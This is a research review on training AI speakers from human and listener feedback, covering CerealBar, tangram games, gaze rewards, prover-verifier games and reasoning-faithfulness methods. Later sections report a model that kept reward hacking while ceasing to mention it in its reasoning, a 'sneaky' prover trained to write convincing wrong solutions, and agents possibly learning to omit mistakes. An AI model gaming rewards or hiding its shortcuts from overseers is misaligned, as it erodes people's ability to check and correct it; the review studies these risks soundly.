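In the version of CerealBar used by Kojima and colleagues, the system leads and a person follows. A planning program with fixed rules chooses the cards that will complete the next set, finds the shortest paths to them, and moves the leader. A neural network turns the follower's part of the plan into an English instruction, and only this network learns. It started with part of GPT-2, an early language model, and was first trained on 7,147 examples from games between people. In pilot tests, a worse starting model frustrated people, and the system learned little from their responses.

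The follower does not see the plan. When they finish or give up, the game shows them a map with their own path and asks two yes-or-no questions. One is whether they followed every part of the instruction and found everything correct. The other is whether the instruction was grammatical and well written. Three rules turn the response into training examples:

1. If either answer is no, the instruction becomes a negative example for the system's plan.
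2. If both answers are yes, the instruction becomes a positive example for the path the person actually took.
3. If both answers are yes and the person carried out the plan, the instruction also becomes a positive example for the plan.

For most instructions, carrying out the plan means getting the right cards, by whatever route.

Suppose the plan is to collect a card with two green stars, but a card with three green stars is also nearby, and the network writes "turn left and get the green stars".

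| What the person does | Followed correctly? | Well written? | Examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the two-star card | Yes | Yes | Positive for the person's path, positive for the plan |
| Collects the three-star card | Yes | Yes | Positive for the path to the three-star card |
| Finds no green stars and gives up | No | Yes | Negative for the plan |

In the second row, which is the unusual case, the person did not carry out the system's two-star plan. But they followed the sentence in good faith, so their path is evidence of what it means to a reader, and the network learns that the sentence suits a trip to the three-star card. The rules do not add a negative example for the two-star plan, so they never directly penalise the sentence for failing.

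Negative examples need careful handling. Training raises the probability of the instructions in positive examples and lowers it for those in negative ones, and it measures both on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero. Training could therefore go on improving its score by making a bad sentence ever less likely, at the expense of everything else. To prevent this, Kojima and colleagues multiply each example by a weight $w_i$ when they calculate how to adjust the network:

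$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, \nabla \log P(x_i \mid s_i,\rho_i;\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $x_i$ an instruction, $s_i$ the situation, $\rho_i$ the plan or path, and $y_i$ either +1 or −1. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's current settings. Positive examples always have a weight of 1. For negative examples, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{P(x_i \mid s_i,\rho_i;\theta)}{P(x_i \mid s_i,\rho_i;\theta_q)}$$

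where $\theta_q$ is the version of the network that wrote the instruction. If that version gave the sentence a probability of 0.02 and the current one gives it 0.002, the weight is 0.1. A bad example thus loses influence as the network unlearns it. In effect, training now lowers the ratio $w_i$ itself, which can't fall below zero. Without the weights, negative examples made the system largely unusable.

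### Results over fourteen rounds

In each round, the network stayed unchanged for about 100 games, and the researchers then retrained it on all the data collected so far. Over 14 rounds, people received 27,031 instructions in 1,445 games. The total cost was $2,895, or about 11 cents per instruction.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions after which the person completed the planned task | 44.7% | 79.3% |
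| "Yes" to having followed the instruction correctly | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| "Yes" to the instruction being well written | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Distance between the person's path and the plan | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| Game score | 4.5 | 10.4 |

The network improved most on plans that were hard to describe. By the end, completion had risen from 10% to 72% for plans with two cards and from 2% to 33% for plans with three.

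A general improvement in the players can't explain the gain. In the last round, Kojima and colleagues brought back the first model and assigned games at random to it and the new model, without telling people which one they had. The first model reached 45.1%, almost exactly its original result. Longer training can't explain the gain either. A model trained only on the original data, but for as many steps as the final one, reached 49.6%.

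Neither check rules out that people had learned the particular habits of the later models, since this would not have helped them with the first model. Testing the final model with newcomers would settle this question.

In a separate experiment, several versions of the system learned side by side for seven rounds. One ignored the two questions and treated an instruction as a positive example if the person completed the plan and as a negative one if they didn't. People completed tasks about as often with this version as with the full system, but they were less likely to say they had followed the instructions correctly. This implicit feedback was therefore enough to get people to the right cards, and the questions mainly helped the system produce instructions that seemed right to them. Another version learned only from positive examples and did slightly worse.

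The researchers also compared their method with ordinary supervised training. After each round, they gave a second system as many new human-written instructions as the first had gained examples from its own games. The system that learned from people's behaviour had the higher overall completion rate throughout, though not consistently for plans with two or three cards. The human-written instructions described plans made by human leaders, which differ from the planning program's, so the supervised system was trained on a slightly different task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that behaviour is more informative than a well-written instruction, but it does show that a working system can get useful training data from its users without paying anyone to write instructions.

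### Shorter instructions with missing details

As the instructions improved, they also became shorter and used fewer different words. This was partly desirable because the network stopped mentioning things that weren't there, but it also left out landmarks that people needed to find a card.

Kojima and colleagues classified the faults in 100 unsuccessful instructions from the first round and 100 from the last. An instruction counted as unsuccessful if the person did not carry out the plan or answered no to either question. Underspecified instructions, which leave out necessary details, rose from 8 of the 100 to 26. These counts exaggerate the change, because unsuccessful instructions fell from 68.5% of all instructions to 26.8%. Multiplying the counts by these rates gives a rough estimate that underspecified instructions rose from 5.5% to 7.0% of all instructions.

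| Fault | Per 100 unsuccessful instructions, round 1 | Round 14 | Estimated share of all instructions, round 1 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or extra cards | 75 | 39 | 51.4% | 10.5% |
| Wrong direction | 30 | 35 | 20.6% | 9.4% |
| Wrong actions or conditions | 28 | 14 | 19.2% | 3.8% |
| Irrelevant landmarks | 13 | 1 | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| Implausible instructions | 11 | 1 | 7.5% | 0.3% |
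| Underspecification | 8 | 26 | 5.5% | 7.0% |

Underspecification was the only fault that did not become rarer. Its rate rose from 5.5% to 7.0%, but this rise is within the margin of error and may not reflect a real increase.

The true figures are probably higher, because the samples exclude vague instructions that worked. If a follower wanders until the right card comes into view and then answers yes twice, the training signal records two successes, just as it would if the follower had walked straight to the card. Kojima and colleagues suggest this as one reason the language shrank. The completion rate for one-card plans also dipped slightly in later rounds. Those plans usually send the follower further, so landmarks matter more.

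The vocabulary probably also shrank because the network increasingly learned from its own sentences. Each round added thousands of instructions it had written, which reinforced the words it already used most. Vocabulary shrank faster in the version without negative examples, perhaps because negative examples stop the network from concentrating on a few phrases.

Pairs of people also become briefer with practice, and the pairs in *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019) still made hardly any mistakes. But each pair could rely on what they had already said to each other, whereas the CerealBar network became briefer even with people who had no such history with it.

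One possible remedy is to give less credit for a success that involved a long detour. The researchers measured the distance between each path and the plan, but they used it only for evaluation and list it among the signals that future systems could learn from. The average distance fell by half over the study, so people were not wandering more overall, though much of that drop must come from fewer instructions sending them to the wrong card. Rewarding brevity would not help, because it would train the network to leave out even more.

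### Adding people's own descriptions

If a network's language narrows because it learns from its own sentences, new human sentences should slow the narrowing. Gul and Artzi (2024), in *COGEN*, tested this with a reference game in which a single model plays both roles with people. The players see ten similar tangrams, and the speaker describes one of them. The model was first trained on only 104 successful games between people. It then had four rounds of play and retraining, with 2,000 games in each role in the first round and 500 more in each later round.

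Each game gives the model a reward of +1 if the listener picks the right picture and −1 otherwise. Gul and Artzi connected the two roles in two ways:

- They shared data between them. If a person writes "swan facing right" and the model picks the right picture, the model also stores the phrase as a good description to use when it is the speaker.
- They let the model check its own messages. As the speaker, it drafts several descriptions and sends the one that its listening side finds most likely to identify the target.

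With both connections, people's success at identifying the model's targets rose from 52% to 78%. With neither, it rose from 48% to about 61%. The connected system had already passed that result in its second round, with less than a third of the data. When the researchers brought back the connected system's first model in the last round, people did only 2.6 percentage points better with it than at the start.

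The vocabulary still shrank in every version, but least in the fully connected one. The unconnected system drifted away from human language while the connected one moved closer, according to an automatic measure of similarity to human text. Both methods contributed, and the shared human descriptions mattered most for avoiding drift. This remedy works only if people also write messages of the same kind, so it would suit a team in which anyone can give instructions, but not one in which only the agents do.

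Gul and Artzi shared only successful games between the roles, because a wrong pick could mean that the description was false or ambiguous, or that the listener made a careless mistake. They kept the same group of workers throughout, so the study can't show how newcomers would have coped with the final model. The experiment, including all its comparison systems, cost $12,980.

### Learning from the wrong choice

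A listener's wrong pick can be more useful when there are few alternatives. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) placed a speaker and a listener at different points in a realistic 3D room containing three balls. The speaker sees the target ball in blue, but all three look red to the listener, so the speaker has to describe the target's location in a way that makes sense from the listener's position.

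The researchers had LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes pictures and text, write one description for each of 200 rooms, and three people responded to each. If the speaker meant ball A and the listener chose ball B, the description probably fits B better. One of their training methods rewards the speaker for the difference

$$P(x \mid B) - P(x \mid A)$$

where $P(x \mid B)$ is the probability that the speaker would use description $x$ for ball B. This follows the same reasoning as the CerealBar rule that reuses a mistaken path. But it also makes the description less likely for the ball it failed to identify, which the CerealBar rule does not. It's a preference between two targets for the same message, and listeners express it just by choosing.

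| How the speaker learned | Success with people | Average length in text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.7% | 61.1 |
| From successes only, with an automated listener | 61.5% | 41.7 |
| From successes only, with human listeners | 65.6% | 54.6 |
| From chosen and intended balls, with an automated listener | 66.7% | 19.8 |
| From chosen and intended balls, with human listeners | 69.2% | 15.6 |
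| From human-written descriptions | 67.9% | 16.8 |
| Human speakers, for comparison | 91.3% | 15.8 |

These results come from 195 rooms, so gaps of two or three points between rows mean little. In a larger test with 1,375 rooms, the speaker trained on human choices with the paired method improved from 58.9% to 69.3%. The 200 descriptions and 600 choices were enough to lift it above GPT-4o, which scored 67.1% and was much stronger than the speaker before training.

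Descriptions shrank to a quarter of their original length, yet the share that was truly ambiguous fell from 43.6% to 36.0%. One reason may be that the listener had to choose from a fixed view. A CerealBar player can make up for a missing detail by looking around until the right card appears, but nobody in this game could do that, so vague descriptions led to wrong picks. The original descriptions were also very wordy, so there was plenty to cut. Tang and colleagues trained the speaker only once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its language would have narrowed over many rounds.

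### Following the listener's eyes

A choice provides one piece of feedback for a whole sentence and doesn't reveal which words helped. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, use where a listener looks as a signal for each word. They took recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to descriptions of objects in photographs, and trained a model to predict where a listener would look after each word. A speaker then learned from these predictions. In one version, the reward for word $t$ is the progress of the listener's gaze towards the target:

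$$r_t = \frac{d(g_{t-1}, b) - d(g_t, b)}{d(g_0, b)}$$

Here $d(g_t,b)$ is the distance between the point of gaze and a box around the target. If a word brings the gaze from 60% of its starting distance to 20%, the reward for that word is 0.4. In another version, the whole description is rewarded if the gaze lands on the target at any point. For comparison, a third speaker learned only from whether another model pointed to the right object at the end. All three speakers then described objects aloud to people.

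| Speaker | People who found the target | Average number of words | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 s |
| Final choice only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 s |
| Gaze reaches the target at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 s |
| Progress of the gaze, word by word | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 s |
| Human descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 s |

The word-by-word reward shortened messages by almost three-quarters without lowering the success rate, but the speaker with the highest success rate produced the longest descriptions in the table. In an analysis of 50 examples, training on gaze removed redundant words but made more descriptions ambiguous. The better speaker depends on whether mistakes or delays do more harm.

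People's eye movements entered this training only through the gaze model, which stood in for a human listener. The gaze model learned only from recordings that ended with the person looking at the right object, so its training included no examples of listeners who ended up confused. An agent that followed a real teammate's gaze would also get feedback on failures, but it would need an eye tracker.

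### Learning from what people say next

In a conversation, people also react in words, for example by saying "good", rephrasing a request, or asking the system to undo what it just did. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on these reactions in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. A person describes three to five of ten tangrams over several turns, and the model selects or deselects pictures. After each round of games, the original version of the model reads the conversations and judges whether each reaction was positive or negative, so people don't have to rate anything. Training then reinforces the actions that received a positive reaction.

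Over six rounds, the share of games completed rose from 31% to 82%. The first model, brought back in the last round, completed 33%. The model's judgments of people's responses did not have to be perfect. When it marked an action as positive, outside annotators agreed in over 90% of cases that the action had at least not displeased the person. The model could recognise approval even when it was poor at the game, because "good" means much the same in any task.

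The versions that used negative reactions did worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a complaint rules out one action but doesn't show which of the many others would have been right. Negative examples were mildly useful in CerealBar. The labels there came from direct answers to questions, whereas here a model had to interpret remarks. The training methods also differed.

The learning system in this study was the listener, so the result doesn't yet show that people's reactions can improve an agent's own messages. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) has the same limit, since its 100 participants taught their own wording to a computer that started with no knowledge of language. But the method could also train an agent that gives instructions. Unlike CerealBar followers, who couldn't ask questions, a follower who replies "which one?" gives clear evidence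 that an instruction was incomplete, before any wandering can hide the problem.

### Human feedback for teams of agents

All the speakers above write in English to one listener at a time. Work that uses human feedback in multi-agent training mostly concerns what agents do rather than what they tell people. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such methods typically use the feedback as data for training an agent's policy. It proposes a way to calculate which intervention would best move the whole system towards a desired outcome.

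In *M3HF* (2025), a person watches a team of agents and comments on their behaviour at most five times during training. The system extracts the advice from each comment and adjusts the agents' rewards accordingly. A few comments can influence many simulated games, so the approach takes far less human effort than collecting a response to every message. The method adjusts rewards for the task, though in principle someone could comment on the messages as well.

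In *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, a summary of thesis research, Mattson (2026) writes that learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences has not yet been fully extended to teams of robots. One obstacle is that a single person can't steer several robots at once, so Mattson has the person demonstrate with each robot in turn. This performed more than three times as well as several other single-teacher methods. The demonstrations teach the robots how to move together, and people do not need to interpret any messages from the robots.

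### Can people's responses shape an invented code?

Very little research uses human responses to train a code that is not a human language. A small example comes from Roy, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their robot has to convey by sound whether it is stuck, making progress or finished. It has 27 sounds, made by combining three speeds, three numbers of beats and three changes in pitch. The system learns which sound to use for each state as follows:

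1. Choose a sound for the state. The program adds a bonus for rarely tried sounds to each sound's estimated value, and plays the one with the highest total.
2. Ask the person which state they think the robot is in, and how confident they are on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Set the reward to the confidence score if the guess is right and to minus that score if it is wrong.
4. Update the sound's value to the average of its rewards so far. Stop when the person has recognised the best sound several times in a row, or after 60 attempts.

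If a person hears a sound meant to signal "stuck" and guesses "making progress" with a confidence of 8, the sound's value becomes −8. If they later recognise it with a confidence of 6, the value rises to −1. When someone associates a sound with one state, the program also lowers the sound's value for the other two.

In a screen-based study with 24 people, participants identified the robot's state more accurately after this training. Learning was much faster when it started from sounds that earlier participants had suggested, and changes in pitch had the largest influence on how people interpreted a sound. Participants heard many sounds between the first and last tests, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. The code also has only three meanings. When the method has no earlier suggestions to start from, it tries every option with a person, which would quickly become impractical with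 more meanings.

Cost is one reason such studies are rare. At CerealBar's price of 11 cents per instruction, collecting one human response to each of CommNet's 8.6 million training games would cost over $900,000. To avoid this expense, Vaduguru and colleagues trained their speaker with a model listener and brought in people only afterwards.

People would also understand an invented code much less well than English at first. CerealBar's first model got people to the right place 45% of the time. With nine unknown tokens for nine places, people would guess right about 11% of the time and might lose patience, as they did with the weaker models in the CerealBar pilots. The system would also learn less from their mistakes, because they would only be guessing at arbitrary tokens, whereas the path someone takes after misreading an English instruction shows what the words mean to an English speaker.

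It might be more practical to train a code in simulation first, using prototype tokens or a link to human words, and then adjust it based on people's choices. A game such as Parent and Lost Child would suit this, because the child's token and the parent's search path are the same kind of data as a CerealBar instruction and the path that follows it. But the parent can also explore, so the training signal would have to account for detours. Otherwise, it could reward tokens that don't help.

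## Language-model studies: rewarding readable text and testing whether it is reliable

Agents built on language models write in human language from the start, so people don't have to decipher an unknown code. But training may make the text harder to follow, and clear text may misrepresent what the agent is doing. Text is readable if a person can follow and check it, and faithful if it reflects what determined the agent's answer or action. A search robot's message "I skipped the east room because the door was locked" is readable, but it is unfaithful if the robot skipped the room to save time.

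Most of the evidence comes from single models that write out their reasoning before answering a question, and few studies cover messages to a teammate.

### Prover-verifier training

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training continued, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

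Their remedy uses two models. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scores how convincing they are. An instruction assigns the prover one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, so that it learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. Train the prover. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do.
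3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and begin again.

The sneaky solutions teach the verifier to catch errors, which makes it harder for the helpful prover to earn reward by merely sounding right.

The reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

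A correct solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. Suppose a batch of four solutions has an average score of 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | $V'$ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but loses a point even in the helpful role, because the verifier rated it less convincing than average. This scoring therefore rewards the prover for writing solutions that a weaker reader can follow.

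Training went well when pretraining the verifier had taken between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computation as pretraining the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

### Can people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, no calculator or scratch paper, and no feedback on their answers. Each worked for at most four hours. The researchers excluded four people whose judgements were no better than chance, and report collecting 15,983 judgements.

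People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from the model before training, although the trained prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They show the accuracies only in graphs, so it is hard to tell exactly how much people improved.

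The contractors saw solutions from different stages of training in random order, with a balance of correct and incorrect ones, which strengthens the test. But the researchers left out about a third of the problems in each round, those for which the sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The results therefore describe problems that were moderately difficult for the model.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting errors in these solutions over the rounds, but this comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

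Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether a reader can verify a solution, regardless of how the model reached it. A solution can therefore be legible without being faithful, because a prover could find an answer one way and write it up another without making the solution harder to check.

### Rewarding the speaker when listeners agree

REMUL, a method from Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, addresses faithfulness more directly. It rests on the hypothesis that reasoning which other models can follow will also be more faithful. The training works as follows:

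1. A speaker model writes its reasoning and an answer $a$.
2. A program cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three listener models continue from each cut-off point and give their own answers.
4. The speaker earns one point for each of these nine answers that matches its own.

$$r_{match} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the answer of listener $i$ after cut-off point $j$. The reward counts agreement whether or not the answer is correct. A separate training stage therefore teaches the speaker correct answers, adjusting only the probability of the words in the final answer and not the wording of the reasoning.

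To test faithfulness, Sivakumaran and colleagues added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is Option A". When the hint changed the speaker's answer, they checked whether the explanation mentioned the hint. The next table shows their results for one model, Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning questions. Another language model supplied the legibility scores.

| What training rewarded | Correct answers | Changed answers that credit the hint | Legibility score |
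|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Agreement among listeners | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Both, in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| Both, in separate stages (REMUL) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |
| Crediting the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | not reported |

Rewarding only correct answers made the reasoning less legible and less faithful, and rewarding only agreement made the answers less accurate. REMUL avoided most of both losses, but its gains are modest. After training, nearly a third of the changed answers still did not credit the hint. On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 33.3%, which is only two or three more correct answers out of 120.

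In the last row, training targeted a single test of honesty. The speaker then credited hints far more often, but two other tests suggested that it relied less on its written reasoning than before. In these tests, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. If a model still reaches the right answer, the reasoning probably had little influence on the answer.

Readability can also improve while faithfulness declines. On the hardest questions, the single combined reward raised the legibility score from 91.2 to 92.6, but the share of changed answers that credited the hint fell from 56.7% to 52.4%.

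The results also depended on the choice of listeners. Most of the gains disappeared with one randomly chosen listener at a time. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker's own model, accuracy stayed up but faithfulness improved less. This fits the earlier finding that agents trained with many partners communicate better with people, although no people read the reasoning in this study.

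### Other ways to use a listener

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger "senior" model and a weaker "junior" one solve school mathematics problems together. After each unit of text, such as a word or sentence, a coin toss determined which model would write the next. Training updated only the senior and reinforced only solutions that ended in the right answer. The senior therefore did best when it wrote text the junior could continue without making a mistake.

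At the start, 99% of the senior's solutions used a special calculation notation that the junior did not use. Within 20 training updates, that share fell to 0%. When the junior wrote in another language, such as German or Bulgarian, the senior switched to that language without being instructed to. The senior's accuracy when working alone stayed above the junior's.

Dropping a notation is an easy change, however, so the result doesn't show that a senior can make a difficult idea understandable. If training reinforces the junior's words along with the senior's, some of the effect could also be imitation. West and colleagues hope the method will eventually keep very capable models intelligible to people, but these experiments used two small models from the Llama-2 family.

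Both of these methods give the listener the same question as the speaker. In a team, messages usually matter because the reader lacks some information. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, come closer to this situation. A speaker reads a passage and summarises it for a listener, which must answer a question from the summary alone. The score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{ROUGE}(a_p, a_{gt}) - \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|}$$

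where ROUGE measures the overlap between the listener's answer $a_p$ and the correct answer $a_{gt}$, $|s|$ and $|c|$ are the lengths of the summary and the passage, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of length. Without this cost, the speaker could simply copy the whole passage.

The length penalty led to summaries that left out words such as "the" and "of", much like the shortened descriptions in the success-and-cost study. Penalizing text to which the listener model assigned low probability instead kept the grammar close to the original model's. A limit based on how hard text is to predict may therefore suit messages to people better than a word count. The listener's settings were fixed, so it could not adapt to odd phrasing, but Stöpler and colleagues note that a speaker can still learn to exploit a fixed listener's quirks.

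*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) applies the idea to models that judge which image people would prefer. A fixed listener reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability $p$ to the correct image. The model earns

$$r = r_{fmt} + 0.5\,r_{acc} + 0.5\max(0,\,p-0.5)$$

where $r_{fmt}$ is 1 if the answer has the required format and $r_{acc}$ is 1 if it is correct. A listener with 90% confidence in the correct image thus adds 0.2 to the reward. This improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. But the listener term rewards explanations for being convincing, and a convincing explanation may not describe how the model made its choice.

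*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) presents a training environment that extends rewards for successful communication to whole conversations. Language models play games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain other words and a partner guesses it. Training a small Llama model to imitate successful games improved its play in new rounds of the same games but harmed its other skills. Learning from its own games gave more balanced gains. Because both players were models, their success shows that they understood each other, but a person might not have understood them as well.

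### Keeping the reasoning in one language

A reward can also act on the text itself, without a listener. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this after an early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed languages within the same chain of thought. Its training had rewarded correct answers, which gave it no reason to stay in one language. For its successor, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

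$$R_{language} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If 150 of 200 words are in English and English is the target, the reward is 0.75.

DeepSeek tested the reward's effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent. Performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. DeepSeek accepted this drop because the output was easier for people to read.

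This is a much weaker requirement than being understandable. A paragraph written entirely in English would get the full score under the formula even if it skipped essential steps or gave a false reason. The benefit also may not extend to every language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in eight languages. The model reasoned consistently in the right language for English and Chinese, but not for Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

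### Penalising what a model admits

All of these rewards favour text with a certain form, such as reasoning in one language or reasoning that a listener can continue. Training can instead act on unwelcome content. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task.

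A model can avoid such a penalty in two ways. It can stop taking shortcuts, or it can stop writing about them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
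| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Features associated with hacks rose by 26% in the solutions, although the drop in telltale words would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This is a rough calculation, since the features may not track the number of hacks exactly.

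In a comparable Google run, where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably why the model in the affected run stopped mentioning it. Both were existing runs rather than a planned experiment, and the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

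The studies therefore answer different questions:

| Study | What training acted on | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Form: correct solutions that convince a verifier | Whether people can check the text |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Form: reasoning that leads listeners to the same answer | Faithfulness, accuracy and legibility to a model |
| West and colleagues | Form: text that a weaker model can continue | Notation, language and accuracy |
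| *DeepSeek-R1* | Form: words in the target language | Language consistency and task performance |
| Google | Content: a penalty that reached discussion of shortcuts | Whether the reasoning still mentioned shortcuts |

Rewarding form is safer than penalizing admissions, but it can still affect content. After REMUL training, the speaker wrote phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" less often. On the hardest questions, they fell from 4.4 to 3.7 per answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues count this as clearer reasoning, and it may well be, but if some of these phrases marked real uncertainty, readers lost useful information. A speaker that has to convince a listener may gain by leaving out doubts.

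### People's opinions of language-model teammates

In the experiments with people described earlier, opinions of a language-model teammate did not always match performance. They matched for the household robot MICoBot, but in the photograph games of the success-and-cost study, people responded faster to the brief speaker without clearly preferring it. In CerealBar, people favoured one version of the system over another in their answers, although they completed tasks about as often with both.

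Workload and trust need their own measures, because a task score might not reveal problems such as the disruption that people reported in *From Assumptions to Actions*. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a study of people making complex decisions with AI help, recorded team performance, how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer, several kinds of trust, and mental demand, time pressure and effort. It also measured whether people relied on the system appropriately. This matters especially for readable text, because a well-written but false message could raise trust while lowering performance.

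None of these teammate experiments deliberately varied whether the agent's messages were faithful. The closest test is the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, in which people tried to find errors in sneaky solutions. But those people were checking mathematics, not working with the model on a shared task.

### From reasoning to team messages

Listener-based rewards should be fairly easy to adapt to teams, since the training only needs a reader and a way to tell whether the reader succeeded. The finding that several different listeners work better than one is also likely to be useful, because a team message would need to make sense to a new member, and training with a single listener can reward conventions that only that listener understands.

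Checking is much harder in a team, however. A reader can spot an arithmetic error on the page, but a teammate elsewhere can't tell from the message "the east room is clear" whether the agent entered the room, and neither can a listener model that reads only the message. A test of faithfulness would have to compare messages with a record of what the agent saw and did. Time is another obstacle. People had up to 45 seconds to check a short mathematics solution, while drivers in Traffic Junction responded in about one second.

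Google's result suggests a risk for agents that learn from people's reactions. If an agent writes "I dropped the box" and its teammate replies with annoyance, a system that treats the reply as negative feedback on the message may learn to report fewer accidents. Low ratings for "I don't know" or "I skipped that step" could similarly discourage those admissions. No study described here has tested this with messages between teammates. The Google run penalized private reasoning, so the effect on messages could be weaker or stronger.

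A suitable experiment would train three versions of the same agent: one rewarded when its teammate understands a message, one rewarded when the teammate approves of it, and one with no reward for communication. The researchers would then create situations in which each version makes mistakes, and compare its messages with the record of its actions. New participants would use these messages to decide what to do. The results would show whether people understood the agent, whether it reported its mistakes, and whether rewarding approval had led it to omit them.
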